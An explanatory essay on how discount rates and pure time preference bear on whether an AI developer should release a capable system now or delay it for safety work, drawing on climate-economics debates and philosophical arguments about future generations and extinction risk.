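# Discounting in AI development: weighing present benefits against distant catastrophic risks

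## The decision and how discounting enters it

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Governments do it when they compare the cost of building a railway with the journeys people will make on it forty years later. Climate economists have argued for decades over how steeply to discount, because the costs of cutting emissions fall early and most of the benefits fall late. AI development raises a similar problem. A company that has finished a capable AI system can release it at once, which helps people now, or spend longer on tests and safeguards, which may lower the chance of a catastrophe later. Over a long horizon, a difference of a few percentage points in the discount rate is enough to change the decision from holding the system back to releasing it.

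### Release now or hold for a year

In the simplest version a developer has two options. It can release the system today, or it can hold the system for a year, work on its safety, and then release it. Holding costs users a year of benefit. It also lowers the one-time risk, x, which is the probability that launching the system causes a catastrophe. Everything else stays fixed: users get the same system a year late, and no rival fills the gap in the meantime. (A rival with a similar product would change both sides of the comparison, since users would lose less from the delay and the delay would remove less of the world's risk.)

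A present benefit is whatever the system adds to people's wellbeing in the year after release, beyond what they could get from existing tools. Examples include hours saved at work and illnesses diagnosed sooner. The developer's revenue is at best a rough measure of these gains. Ordinary harms in the same year, such as fraud or bad medical advice, are subtracted. A catastrophe is an enormous and permanent loss, either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Permanence matters because a loss that continues forever can add up to more than a temporary loss that is much larger each year.

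People often describe this as a choice between present benefits and distant risks, which assumes that any catastrophe is far off. Many forecasters expect the main risks from AI to arise within years, and if a catastrophe follows soon after launch, discounting reduces its weight much less. The example below therefore treats the time between the decision and the catastrophe as a separate quantity that can take any value.

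### Discount factors, discount rates and the Ramsey rule

The discount factor is the weight that an outcome at a given date receives today. The philosopher Greaves gives an example in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic literature. If a society would give up at most 40 pence of consumption now to gain a pound's worth in thirty years, its discount factor for that date is 0.4. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the weight falls as the outcome moves further into the future. At a constant rate r, the factor after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. An outcome a century away keeps 37% of its weight at a rate of 1%, 5% at a rate of 3%, and less than 1% at a rate of 5%.

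Economists usually build the rate out of parts, using the Ramsey rule. It takes its name from Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on how much a society should save founded the subject, although the formula does not appear in that paper, as Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out. The rule is:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, which is the inflation-adjusted money value of the goods and services people use. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing loses weight only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The curvature of utility, γ, is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra pound does them half as much good when γ = 1 and a quarter as much when γ = 2.

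An extra pound at some later date adds wellbeing in proportion to c^(−γ), where c is consumption at that date. If c grows at g a year, the added wellbeing shrinks at γg a year. The weight given to that wellbeing also shrinks at ρ a year because it comes later. The pound's discounted value is the product of the two, so it shrinks at ρ + γg a year.

The inputs vary widely between authors. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A philosopher's guide to discounting*, gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5% for ρ, 0.5 to 4 for γ, and 1 to 3% for g, and adds that γ generally affects the total more than ρ does. The best-known dispute is between two climate economists, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern used ρ = 0.1%, γ = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and g = 2%, which gives 5%. Greaves traces their disagreement over how much climate action is worth its cost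 almost entirely to this difference in rates. That is plausible, because a loss a century away weighs about 37 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

Official rates come from the same kind of sum, combined with a fair amount of judgement. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), for appraising British public projects, reached 3.5% by adding 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growing wealth. In their independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the basic Ramsey sum at 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5%, or 2.375%. They then adjusted for rare disasters and project risk, compared the result with market yields, surveys and foreign practice, and recommended 3%. The University of York (2026) reported that the government made this its headline rate in November 2026.

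### Four reasons to give later outcomes less weight

A single figure such as 3% can blend several reasons for discounting, and they do not all apply to the same things.

Pure time preference gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. A year of good life in 2080 counts for less than one in 2030, even if the two are equally good and equally certain to happen. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether anything justifies this preference.

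The term γg captures a different reason for discounting, which is greater future wealth. If people in 2080 are much richer than people today, an extra pound will do less for them, and we can accept this without caring less about them. This reason depends on growth happening. Mintz-Woo notes that if consumption is going to fall, g is negative and the term has the opposite effect, so a pound for the poorer people of the future counts for more than a pound now.

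Another reason to discount is that the outcome may never arrive, because the one who waits may die or the reward may spoil. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, a comparison of waiting decisions across biology, economics and machine learning, treat this hazard as the most important source of discounting. For humanity as a whole, the relevant figure is the extinction hazard, h, which is the probability that humanity ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Stern set it at 0.1% a year, which leaves about a 90% chance of lasting a century. The Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk also covers lesser disruptions and a small premium for systemic risk. If it covered extinction alone, the chance of lasting a century would be only about 37%. Even with the broader coverage, Freeman and Groom judge that the 1% overstates the risk of total collapse.

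Only background risk belongs in this part of the rate. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that danger that exists whatever the chooser does can work as a discount, but danger that the choice itself creates must be counted as a harm, at the full value of everything it would destroy. If an AI developer added the risk from its own system to the discount rate, a more dangerous system would wrongly give it a reason to care less about the future.

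The remaining reason is the return on invested money. A pound that earns 5% a year after inflation becomes about £11.50 in fifty years, so a project that turns a pound into £10 over the same period is a poor use of the money. In an ideal economy this return would equal the Ramsey rate. In real economies taxes and side effects on third parties make the two differ, and there is still disagreement about which to use. Greaves resolves much of the puzzle by separating two questions. The Ramsey rate is used to judge whether a project is better than spending the money on consumption today, and the return on capital is used to judge whether it is better than some other investment.

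### Why money and lives differ

The arguments from future wealth and from investment returns are about money and apply poorly to lives. Being richer makes an extra pound less valuable to a person, but not an extra year of life. HM Treasury accepts this in its guidance and omits the wealth term for effects on health and life, which lowers the rate from 3.5% to 1.5%. At these rates, a year of life thirty years from now has 64% of the weight of one today, compared with 36% for a pound.

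The chance to earn a return on investment is also a weak reason to discount future lives. A speaker in *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a roundtable from the consultancy York Health Economics Consortium, observes that people cannot trade, save or bank health as they can money. A developer cannot invest the lives its system saves this year to save more lives in 2080. It could invest money and use the proceeds to save lives later, but that is an alternative to holding back the system, and the two should be compared on their merits. If the catastrophe is extinction, the proceeds will be useless.

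Freeman and Groom raise a reasonable objection to giving lives a separate discount rate. They would rather have an appraiser convert health into money at each future date and then apply the ordinary rate. They show that both methods give the same answer if the money value of a healthy year rises by about 2% a year, as the Treasury's older figures for growth and the curvature of utility imply, so the disagreement is about accounting method. It would be a mistake, however, to hold the money value of a life at today's level and then discount it at a rate that includes income growth.

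### The example in full

The cleanest way to avoid that mistake is to measure both sides of the decision in wellbeing. The wealth term then drops out, and the discount rate is ρ alone. This also avoids a technical limit of the Ramsey rate, which economists derive for small changes to an economy on an expected path, so it doesn't cover a change as large as the end of humanity.

Suppose that holding the system costs users an amount of wellbeing b, once. A catastrophe T years from now would destroy wellbeing worth v a year, from that date on and for ever. The loss in any single year t has a weight today of v·e^(−ρt). Adding up all the years from T onwards gives a total of (v/ρ)e^(−ρT). If holding cuts the probability of the catastrophe by Δ, its expected gain is Δ times that total, and holding is right when the gain exceeds b. Rearranged, the condition is:

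Δ > (b/v)ρe^(ρT)

If b/v is 0.02, the year of benefit that users lose is worth 2% of what the catastrophe would destroy in a year, or about a week of it. At ρ = 1%, the endless loss is worth 100 years of v if it starts at once, so holding is justified if it cuts the risk by at least 0.02/100, or 0.02 percentage points. At ρ = 5%, the same loss is worth only 20 years of v, and the threshold is 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would come later, both thresholds are higher, and the one at 5% rises far more.

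| Years until the catastrophe (T) | Smallest cut in risk that justifies holding, ρ = 1% | Smallest cut in risk that justifies holding, ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 0.02 points | 0.16 points |
| 50 | 0.03 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 0.05 points | 15 points |

Suppose a developer believes a year of safety work would cut the risk by half a percentage point. At ρ = 1%, it should hold the system even if the catastrophe is a century away. At 5%, it should hold the system only if the catastrophe would come within about 32 years, and otherwise release it. Both rates therefore lead this developer to the same decision when the catastrophe is near. They can still lead to different decisions for other developers, because the loss is permanent and a higher rate shrinks its later years even if it starts tomorrow. The smallest risk reduction that justifies holding the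 system is 5 times as large at 5% as at 1% when T = 0, and 37 times as large when T = 50.

Without a background extinction hazard, the threshold would approach zero as ρ does, and any cut in risk, however small, would justify the wait. The hazard h keeps the threshold above zero because it adds to ρ in the formula. With no pure time preference and Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold for an immediate catastrophe is 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

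The condition depends heavily on b being a one-off loss. If users lost something every year forever because of the delay, discounting would shrink both sides and the condition would look different. The formula also needs a probability. Freeman and Groom list catastrophic AI disruption, along with nuclear war and asteroid strikes, as a possible case of Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities, and they call discounting "toothless" in such cases. They add that people often claim this kind of uncertainty when probabilities are merely hard to estimate. That caution seems right here, though a developer would still struggle to tell a 0.02-point cut in risk from a 0.1-point cut.

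### Time consistency

A plan is time-consistent if the chooser, on reaching a later date with no new information, still wants to follow it. A single constant discount rate guarantees this. Someone who evaluates the future from year s gives an outcome in year t a weight of e^(−r(t−s)), so an outcome in year 60 gets e^(−50r) times the weight of one in year 10, whatever s is. A developer that plans today to hold a system back in year 10, for the sake of safety in year 60, will therefore weigh the benefit against the danger in the same proportion when year 10 comes. Tannira and Bettencourt reach the same result for a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, where the preference never reverses if the reward grows at a constant rate and the discount rate is also constant.

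Discount rates that depend on how far off an outcome is can break this. HM Treasury's guidance sets a rate of 3.5% a year for the first thirty years and 3% after that. Under this schedule, a plan to spend £100 in year 30 and receive £103.20 in year 31 passes if assessed today, because the rate between those two years is 3%. If an official restarts the schedule next year, both dates will fall within the first thirty years, so the official will apply 3.5% and reject the plan.

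A constant discount rate does not rule out regret, however. Greaves considers someone who discounts the future at a constant rate but gives past and present wellbeing equal weight. Suppose the developer evaluates outcomes this way, with ρ = 5%, a catastrophe fifty years away, and a possible half-point cut in risk. Today the threshold is 1.2 points, so it releases. In year 50, just before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will come, it no longer discounts those fifty years, so the threshold is 0.1 points and the release looks like a mistake. The developer could have predicted this judgement on the day of the launch. Greaves regards such foreseeable regret as arguably less serious than foreseeable backtracking, in which a chooser adopts a plan knowing that it will try to abandon it before carrying it out.

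## Should wellbeing count for less because it comes later?

Once a developer measures both sides of the release decision in wellbeing, the discount rate includes only pure time preference, ρ, and an allowance for the chance that humanity ends for unrelated reasons. Most moral philosophers who have written about ρ think it should be zero. Many economists use a positive figure, and a few philosophers have recently defended one.

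### The case for a zero rate

In his 1928 paper, Ramsey wrote that pure time preference is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He still included it in his formulas, as ρ, partly because people who have this preference will save differently. His own view may have been less firm. In an essay published after his death and quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek, he says that he sees time in perspective, as he sees space, and that the distant end of the world has almost no present value.

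The argument for a zero discount rate on wellbeing starts from the premise that the date of an experience makes no difference to how good or bad it is for the person who has it. A broken leg in 2080 will hurt as much as one in 2030. The next premise is that one person's interests may count for less than another's only because of something morally relevant, such as what each person needs or deserves. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time is no more relevant than their race or gender.

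A further premise is that we should directly count things that tend to accompany a later date, such as greater wealth or uncertainty. Derek Parfit argued for this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and again with the economist Tyler Cowen in 1992. If a forecast for 2080 has only a 50% chance of coming true, we should halve the weight of the outcome because of that probability rather than its date, since some events in 2080 are nearly certain and some next year are not. If all three premises hold, ρ should be zero.

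The philosopher John Broome also objects that discounting makes valuations inconsistent over time. At ρ = 1%, the same wellbeing in 2080 has 61% of full weight for someone deciding in 2030 and full weight for someone deciding in 2080. Broome thinks that rational policymakers cannot hold valuations that they can foresee will conflict. The objection is most serious for rates that change with distance in time, since a constant rate never gives policymakers a reason to change an earlier plan.

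### Comparing time with space

Few people would discount wellbeing for distance in space. A donor in London choosing between two equally effective charities has no reason to prefer one 3,000 kilometres away to one 9,000 kilometres away. Parfit thought we should treat time the same way. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe in 100 years or a much greater one in 200 years, at the same cost and with the same certainty. It seems obvious that we should prevent the greater one, but discounting at ρ = 1% implies that we should do so only if it is at least 2.7 times as bad.

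Defenders of time preference reply that time differs from space because we can influence only what comes later. Lloyd (2021) builds on this difference in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defining a person's region of moral concern as the part of the universe they can still affect. Someone deciding today shares nearly all of that region with people alive next week, but people alive in seventy years can do nothing about the seventy years in between. Lloyd argues that sharing responsibility for a region is a relationship, somewhat like friendship, and that it strengthens the duty to save the people who share it. People alive at the same date share equally large regions with the decision-maker wherever they live, so the view does not lead to discounting for distance in space when lives are at stake.

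In Lloyd's main example, a woman trapped in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the earlier missile. Even if they are right, a discount rate of about 0.26% a year is enough to explain the choice.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared burdens create special duties. They imagine a divorced man who can rescue either his former wife or their daughter from a fire. He and his former wife are now strangers, but they share many duties to the same people. It would be absurd for him to rescue his former wife for that reason. Lloyd avoids this result by counting what people could influence instead of the duties they actually have. Beard and Kaczmarek ask why mere possibility should matter.

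Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument, from the direction of time, seems stronger. Only people alive now can help people alive now, but both present and future people can help those who come later. If everyone cared equally about everyone they could affect, later people would receive more care in total, so Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that we should concentrate somewhat on the present. They answer Parfit's example by arguing that later generations may be able to prevent the later catastrophe themselves. This answer is much weaker for an AI system whose release nobody can reverse, because the people who could prevent the harm are all alive today.

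### Small rates over long periods

A discount rate that looks modest over a decade has extreme effects over centuries. The table shows how many deaths at a later date would count as much as one death today.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 148 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 1.5% | 4.5 | 1,800 | 3.3 million |
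| 3% | 20 | 3.3 million | 11 trillion |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today outweighs the deaths of eight billion people about 2,300 years from now. Lloyd, who defends time preference, finds such results extremely implausible and concludes that the weight on later lives must level off above zero. That rules out a constant positive rate, under which the weight keeps falling toward zero.

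### Partiality towards those near to us

Stern, whose own ρ allows only for the chance of extinction, has called partiality the only ethical argument for a positive rate that has some traction. *The only ethical argument for positive δ* (Mogensen 2022) develops this argument. A man can care more about his wife than about other people without thinking the others have lower moral status. Mogensen argues that, in the same way, people alive now may care most about the next generation, their children, and less about each later generation as family ties weaken. On this view, the extra weight comes from a relationship, so the premise about morally relevant features does not exclude it.

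Parfit had dismissed this idea in less than a page, objecting that special relationships make no difference when we are inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but the case against turning it is much stronger if that person is your own child.

Parfit also objected that kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate, and this objection still holds. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, and only this extra concern shrinks as kinship grows more distant, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. At 1.5%, compounded yearly, a person living 500 years from now would count 1/1,710 as much as one of us. Accepting that would mean valuing one of our own people above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks is excessive clan loyalty. Mogensen suggests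 that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500 of ours.

A simple formula gives the shape. Let f be the weight of a stranger compared with one of our own, and suppose the bonus halves every thirty years, or roughly once a generation. The weight of wellbeing t years from now is then:

w(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/30)

If f is 1/10, the yearly discount rate starts at 2.1% and falls to 0.5% after 150 years and 0.02% after 300. A falling rate can lead a society to abandon its earlier plans. Mogensen accepts this because the later decision-makers are different people with different children, and two people can disagree without either being irrational.

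A harder problem is whose relatives count. Someone in Britain is usually unrelated to anyone in Bangladesh, so kinship gives them no reason to favour people living there today over people who will live there in 2150. Mogensen responds by considering what humanity owes as a group. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save two of them, but only by acting together. Together they have most reason to save their two children, even though neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. All people alive today might likewise have a shared reason to favour the next generation. Mogensen leaves open whether humanity is the kind of group that can have such reasons.

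Minz Woo (2013), in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, replies that we may favour our own only in private life, so a parent may put their child first at home but not when making policy as an official. This reply is strong when the decision-maker is an AI company, because Mogensen's solution requires an agent that acts for everyone alive, and nobody has appointed a company to do that.

### The sacrifice a zero rate may require

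The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment available only to the first generation. Each unit they give up produces a small gain for every later generation, for ever. Without time preference, an endless series of gains outweighs any finite loss, so the first generation should give up nearly everything. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". The economist Tjalling Koopmans described the extreme case as an indefinitely postponed splurge, in which every generation saves for a later one and nobody enjoys the proceeds.

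The simplest growth model shows how much difference ρ makes. Suppose all income comes from capital that earns a constant return r. The Ramsey rule then sets the best growth rate at (r − ρ)/γ, and the share of income that people should save is that growth rate divided by r:

savings share = (r − ρ)/(γr)

With ρ = 0 and γ = 1.5, people should save two-thirds of their income, the figure Arrow found unacceptable. If the return is 5%, raising ρ to 1% lowers this only to 53%, while raising γ to 4 and leaving ρ at zero lowers it to 25%. A modest rate of pure time preference therefore does little to correct excessive saving.

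Discounting may also be the wrong way to protect the present generation from excessive sacrifice. Most people believe that the rich need not give everything they have to the distant poor, but they base this on a limit to what morality can require of anyone, not on the idea that distant lives are worth less. A similar limit could protect the present generation while leaving it free to spend what it does give up wherever this does the most good. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, answers that the two cases differ enormously in scale, since rich countries could end extreme poverty at a fairly small cost, whereas an undiscounted future could make us "slaves to the future". That is a good reason to limit the sacrifice, but a direct cap would do this at least as well as a discount rate.

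A year's delay in releasing an AI system is a small sacrifice by these standards, but the problem returns if the developer applies the same reasoning every year. If cutting risk by just 0.002 percentage points justifies a year's wait, another year of safety work may always achieve that, and users would never get the system. A developer could prevent this by capping the total delay.

### Ranking endless futures

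A more technical argument for discounting is that, without it, we may be unable to rank futures that never end. Suppose we want a ranking that meets three conditions. First, it is neutral between dates, so swapping the wellbeing of two generations makes a future neither better nor worse. Second, a future is worse if one generation loses and nobody gains. Third, the ranking is continuous, meaning that vanishingly small changes cannot make it jump. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond published a proof that no ranking of endless futures can meet all three conditions.

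To see why, imagine an endless future in which the first generation has a wellbeing of 1. Later there is a group of two generations at 0 and 1/2, then a group of three at 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and so on, with one group for every size n. Now lower the first generation to 0 and raise every generation in one group by 1/n. The same levels of wellbeing exist as before, only at different dates, so neutrality makes the two futures equally good. If we choose larger and larger groups, each generation's gain approaches zero but the first generation's loss stays the same, so continuity implies that the loss alone makes the future no worse. That contradicts the condition that a loss with no gains is worse.

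Koopmans showed in 1960 that fairly weak conditions on such rankings imply a discounted sum of wellbeing with a constant rate. Mintz-Woo reports that Broome treats this as a reason to reject Koopmans's continuity condition. Also, the difficulty arises only if the future is certain to be endless. With a constant extinction hazard, the expected total is finite without any pure time preference, provided wellbeing per year does not grow without limit. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine how high the rate should be. A rate of 0.0001% a year would solve the problem as well as 1%, and that lower rate would hardly ever change a developer's decision.

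### The preferences people actually have

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over ρ is largely about where the number should come from. In Mintz-Woo's terms, descriptivists take it from people's observed or stated preferences, and prescriptivists bring in other considerations, including moral theory. Stern is a prescriptivist. Nordhaus fits his figures to observed behaviour, including market returns. Mogensen gives Nordhaus's ρ as 1.5% rather than 1%. At 1.5%, wellbeing a century away would keep 22% of its weight, compared with 90% at Stern's rate.

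Nordhaus accused Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and of relying on a controversial British utilitarian tradition. The charge about utilitarianism is weak, since John Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known modern critic, also rejected pure time preference. The charge about the social planner is stronger, because if citizens are impatient, a government that ignores this is imposing its own values on them.

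There are several problems with inferring ρ from behaviour. A market return does not reveal ρ, because with growth of 2%, a return of 5% fits both ρ = 1% with γ = 2 and ρ = 3% with γ = 1. Broome also objects that the people whose saving and borrowing set the return are all alive today, so those who will bear the later consequences have no say. Finally, citizens still have to decide how much they ought to care about later people, and their current preferences do not settle that.

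The argument from preferences supports discounting better within one life than across generations. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compares impatience with supporting the New York Knicks. Neither preference has much justification, but if satisfying preferences is what matters, both count. This reason for discounting doesn't apply across generations, because there is no single person whose preference we could satisfy.

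Surveys of the public give mixed results. In a 2003 study by the psychologist Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved now, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2%. Lloyd suggests that people may think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. He also reports Frederick's worry that the question may have led respondents to think that later lives should count for less.

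A policy based on people's impatience would not discount at a constant rate. People tend to be very impatient about short delays and less so about long ones, so they often abandon their own plans when the time comes, and many regret it. A government that discounted the same way would often abandon its plans too.

### What experts meant by 2%

The University of Copenhagen, in *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action, but stress ethical considerations* (2023), announced that 91% of philosophers and 77% of economists surveyed were comfortable recommending a social discount rate of 2%. This rate applies to consumption, and most of it comes from the expectation that later people will be richer, so the result is not expert support for caring 2% less about wellbeing with each year that passes.

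*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023), the survey behind the announcement, also reports views on the components of the discount rate. The median philosopher put pure time preference at 0.075% and the curvature of utility at 1.25, while the median economist gave 0.5% and 1. If consumption grows at 1.5% a year, the philosophers' figures give a discount rate of 1.95% and the economists' figures give 2%. The totals are nearly the same because the philosophers' greater concern about inequality between richer and poorer generations offsets their lower time preference.

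A developer that used 2% as its ρ would give wellbeing a century away 14% of its full weight. At the philosophers' median ρ, the weight would be 93%. The 91% figure also comes from a small sample. Nesje and colleagues identified 46 philosophers with relevant publications and 29 replied, but only 11 gave a range of acceptable rates. Ten of those ranges included 2%. Several of the other respondents were reluctant to reduce the ethics of the long term to a few parameters.

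### Users, their children and people not yet born

The people who would benefit from an AI system next year are among those a catastrophe could kill, so for each of them, part of the decision is a trade within one life. If a user would accept some risk in thirty years for a better life now, that preference arguably deserves respect, but it is less clear that it is rational. People often defend discounting their own future on the grounds that less of their present self will be around to experience it. Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that the standard version of this defence supports only a kind of discounting that others can exploit. In any case, users can accept the risk only for themselves, not for their neighbours or children.

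Partiality gives a developer little reason to discount harm to users' children, since users care about them most. It reduces the weight of people born much later, but only down to a minimum. The table below shows how this affects the release decision in the earlier example, with b/v at 0.02 and Stern's extinction hazard included. Each entry is the smallest cut in risk, in percentage points, that justifies holding. The kinship rows use the formula for w(t) above.

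| Weight on later wellbeing | Catastrophe at once | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pure time preference | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Kinship, floor of 1/10 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Kinship, floor of 1/500 | 0.046 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Constant ρ of 1.5% | 0.032 | 0.16 | 95 |

A developer that expects a year of safety work to cut the risk by half a percentage point should hold the system back in every case in the first two columns. The choice of ρ affects this decision only if the catastrophe is centuries away. At 500 years, the shape of the discounting matters a great deal. With a constant rate of 1.5%, the developer would need to cut the risk by 95 points to justify the delay, compared with 1.6 points under kinship discounting with Mogensen's low floor.

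A company might still argue that it owes more to its customers than to strangers. Beard and Kaczmarek say we have special obligations to colleagues, fellow citizens and partners in shared projects, and a company might have modest obligations of this kind to its customers. It owes them honest information and the service they paid for, but not normally an unreleased system by a particular date. Mogensen considers whether living at the same time could justify favouring our contemporaries and concludes that the bond is too weak to matter much, and the bond between a company and its software subscribers does not seem much stronger.

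Special relationships also give us more freedom to choose whom we help than whom we endanger. Mogensen notes that a parent may buy a child an expensive present instead of giving the money to children in extreme poverty, in effect giving the child's wellbeing hundreds or thousands of times more weight. Few people would let the parent endanger other children to get the present. A developer that holds its system back withholds help, whereas one that releases a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Lloyd leaves open whether the duty not to harm weakens with time as the duty to save does, but reports that some people think it weakens faster. Even if it does, that would not excuse a company whose system could harm people alive now.

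The special duty also applies to both sides of the decision, because the company would owe its users protection as well as benefits. Suppose the company cared only about its users. If early release would give each user the equivalent of an extra week of good life, and a catastrophe would take forty years from each, the company should wait whenever waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.05 percentage points. The threshold would be much higher if early release would save many users' lives.

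### Extinction risk under a positive rate

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people worried about human extinction need not reject pure time preference, though they often assume they must. If the future population is big enough, losing 0.01% of all wellbeing in 100,000 years might be as large a loss, in absolute terms, as losing half of all wellbeing today. Discounting makes that distant loss negligible, but extinction removes everything from the date it happens, including the near years that keep most of their weight. A positive discount rate therefore weakens the case for making the far future slightly better much more than it weakens the case for ensuring there is a future. It also weakens the argument for rushing towards advanced technology so that a vast future civilisation can begin sooner, and Beard and Kaczmarek think this rush creates many existential risks.

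They go too far in calling the effect on the case for preventing extinction small and unimportant. In the example above, raising ρ from zero to 1% makes the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay eleven times as large, up from 0.002 to 0.022 points, even if the catastrophe would be immediate. But the developer whose delay would cut the risk by half a point would still wait.

Lloyd reaches a less favourable conclusion about spending on extinction risk. He considers a donor with $3,500, enough to save one life from malaria or, on an optimistic estimate, to add 500 expected lives by reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. Nearly all of those 500 people would live in the very distant future. If the weight on such lives falls clearly below 1/500, the donor should spend the money on malaria. Mogensen's suggested floor is almost exactly 1/500, the weight at which the two options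 are equal. But Lloyd's calculation counts only the additional future lives, not the people the extinction event would kill. If an AI system released this year caused extinction within a decade, it would kill nearly everyone alive today, and even at a ρ of 1.5% their deaths would keep at least 86% of their full weight.

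## Discounting for uncertainty about the future

Someone who sets ρ at zero still has a reason to give later wellbeing less weight, because there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. If humanity faces a constant extinction hazard h, its chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). Expected wellbeing in year t is what people would enjoy if alive, multiplied by that chance, so this is the same as discounting at rate h. *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues 2014) reports that many of the thirteen economists who wrote it accept no other reason for discounting the wellbeing of later generations.

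### The extinction hazard as a discount rate

At Stern's hazard rate (h) of 0.1% a year, wellbeing a century away keeps about 90% of its weight, and the expected length of the future is 1/h, or 1,000 years. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that the same rate implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. It finds a 90% chance of surviving a century plausible, but the other two figures much too pessimistic.

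Only the risk of extinction works as a discount in this way. Even a nuclear war that killed most people would probably leave survivors, whose wellbeing would still count. The risk of such a disaster can even lower the discount rate for money, because an extra pound does more good for people who have become poor. Arrow and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of global disasters, such as a deadly pandemic or another Great Depression, could lower the rate by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points if the curvature of utility is 2.

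### When the decision changes the hazard

A government planning a railway can treat h as given, because the railway will not affect it. An AI developer cannot do this if its own system might cause extinction. Suppose the launch carries a one-time risk x of 1%, on top of Stern's hazard. The weight on wellbeing t years later is then:

(1 − x)e^(−ht)

After a century this is about 90%. If the developer added the 1% to its yearly discount rate instead, the weight would be only 33%. That would be a mistake, because people who survive the launch do not face the launch risk again each year. (A system can also create danger for as long as it operates, or each time its developer makes it more capable, and a single figure for x does not capture this.)

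The developer should instead count the launch risk as a harm, as Beard and Kaczmarek argue. With an expected future of 1,000 years, cutting that risk by half a percentage point gains the equivalent of five years of everyone's wellbeing, while the delay in the earlier example loses about a week.

A successful launch might also lower the background hazard, for instance by helping to prevent pandemics or wars. Delay would then prolong humanity's exposure to the old hazard. Suppose a safe launch would end Stern's 0.1% annual hazard. Holding the system for a year lowers the probability of survival by 0.1 percentage points, so the delay is justified only if it cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.1 points. This threshold is 50 times the 0.002 points that applied when the hazard was fixed. A developer that can cut the launch risk by half a point with a year's delay should still wait, but if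 the hazard that the system would end were 1% a year, it should release the system without the delay.

### Thorstad's argument that high risk lowers the value of prevention

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction often makes preventing it less valuable, because if humanity escapes one danger, it will probably soon fall to another. People who think extinction is likely usually conclude instead that preventing it is especially valuable.

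His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points, so the expected gain is 20% of five centuries, or one century. At a risk of 0.1%, the expected total is 1,000 centuries, but removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by only 0.1 percentage points, so the expected gain is again one century.

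If safety work removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting one century's risk by one point is worth a century when the risk is 1% per century, but only five years when it is 20%. Even a lasting improvement may be worth fairly little. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would gain about 56 years.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis: risk is high now, but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that. Removing this century's risk then gains the following number of centuries:

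1 − (1 − r)^N + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × (1 − s)/s

The first part, 1 − (1 − r)^N, is the gain during the dangerous period and is never more than one century. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. If the danger lasts only this century, with r at 20% and s at 0.1%, the total is 200 centuries. The table gives the gain for other cases, with r still at 20%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
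|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 centuries | 200 centuries | 2,000 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8.8 | 83 | 820 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 3.9 | 30 |
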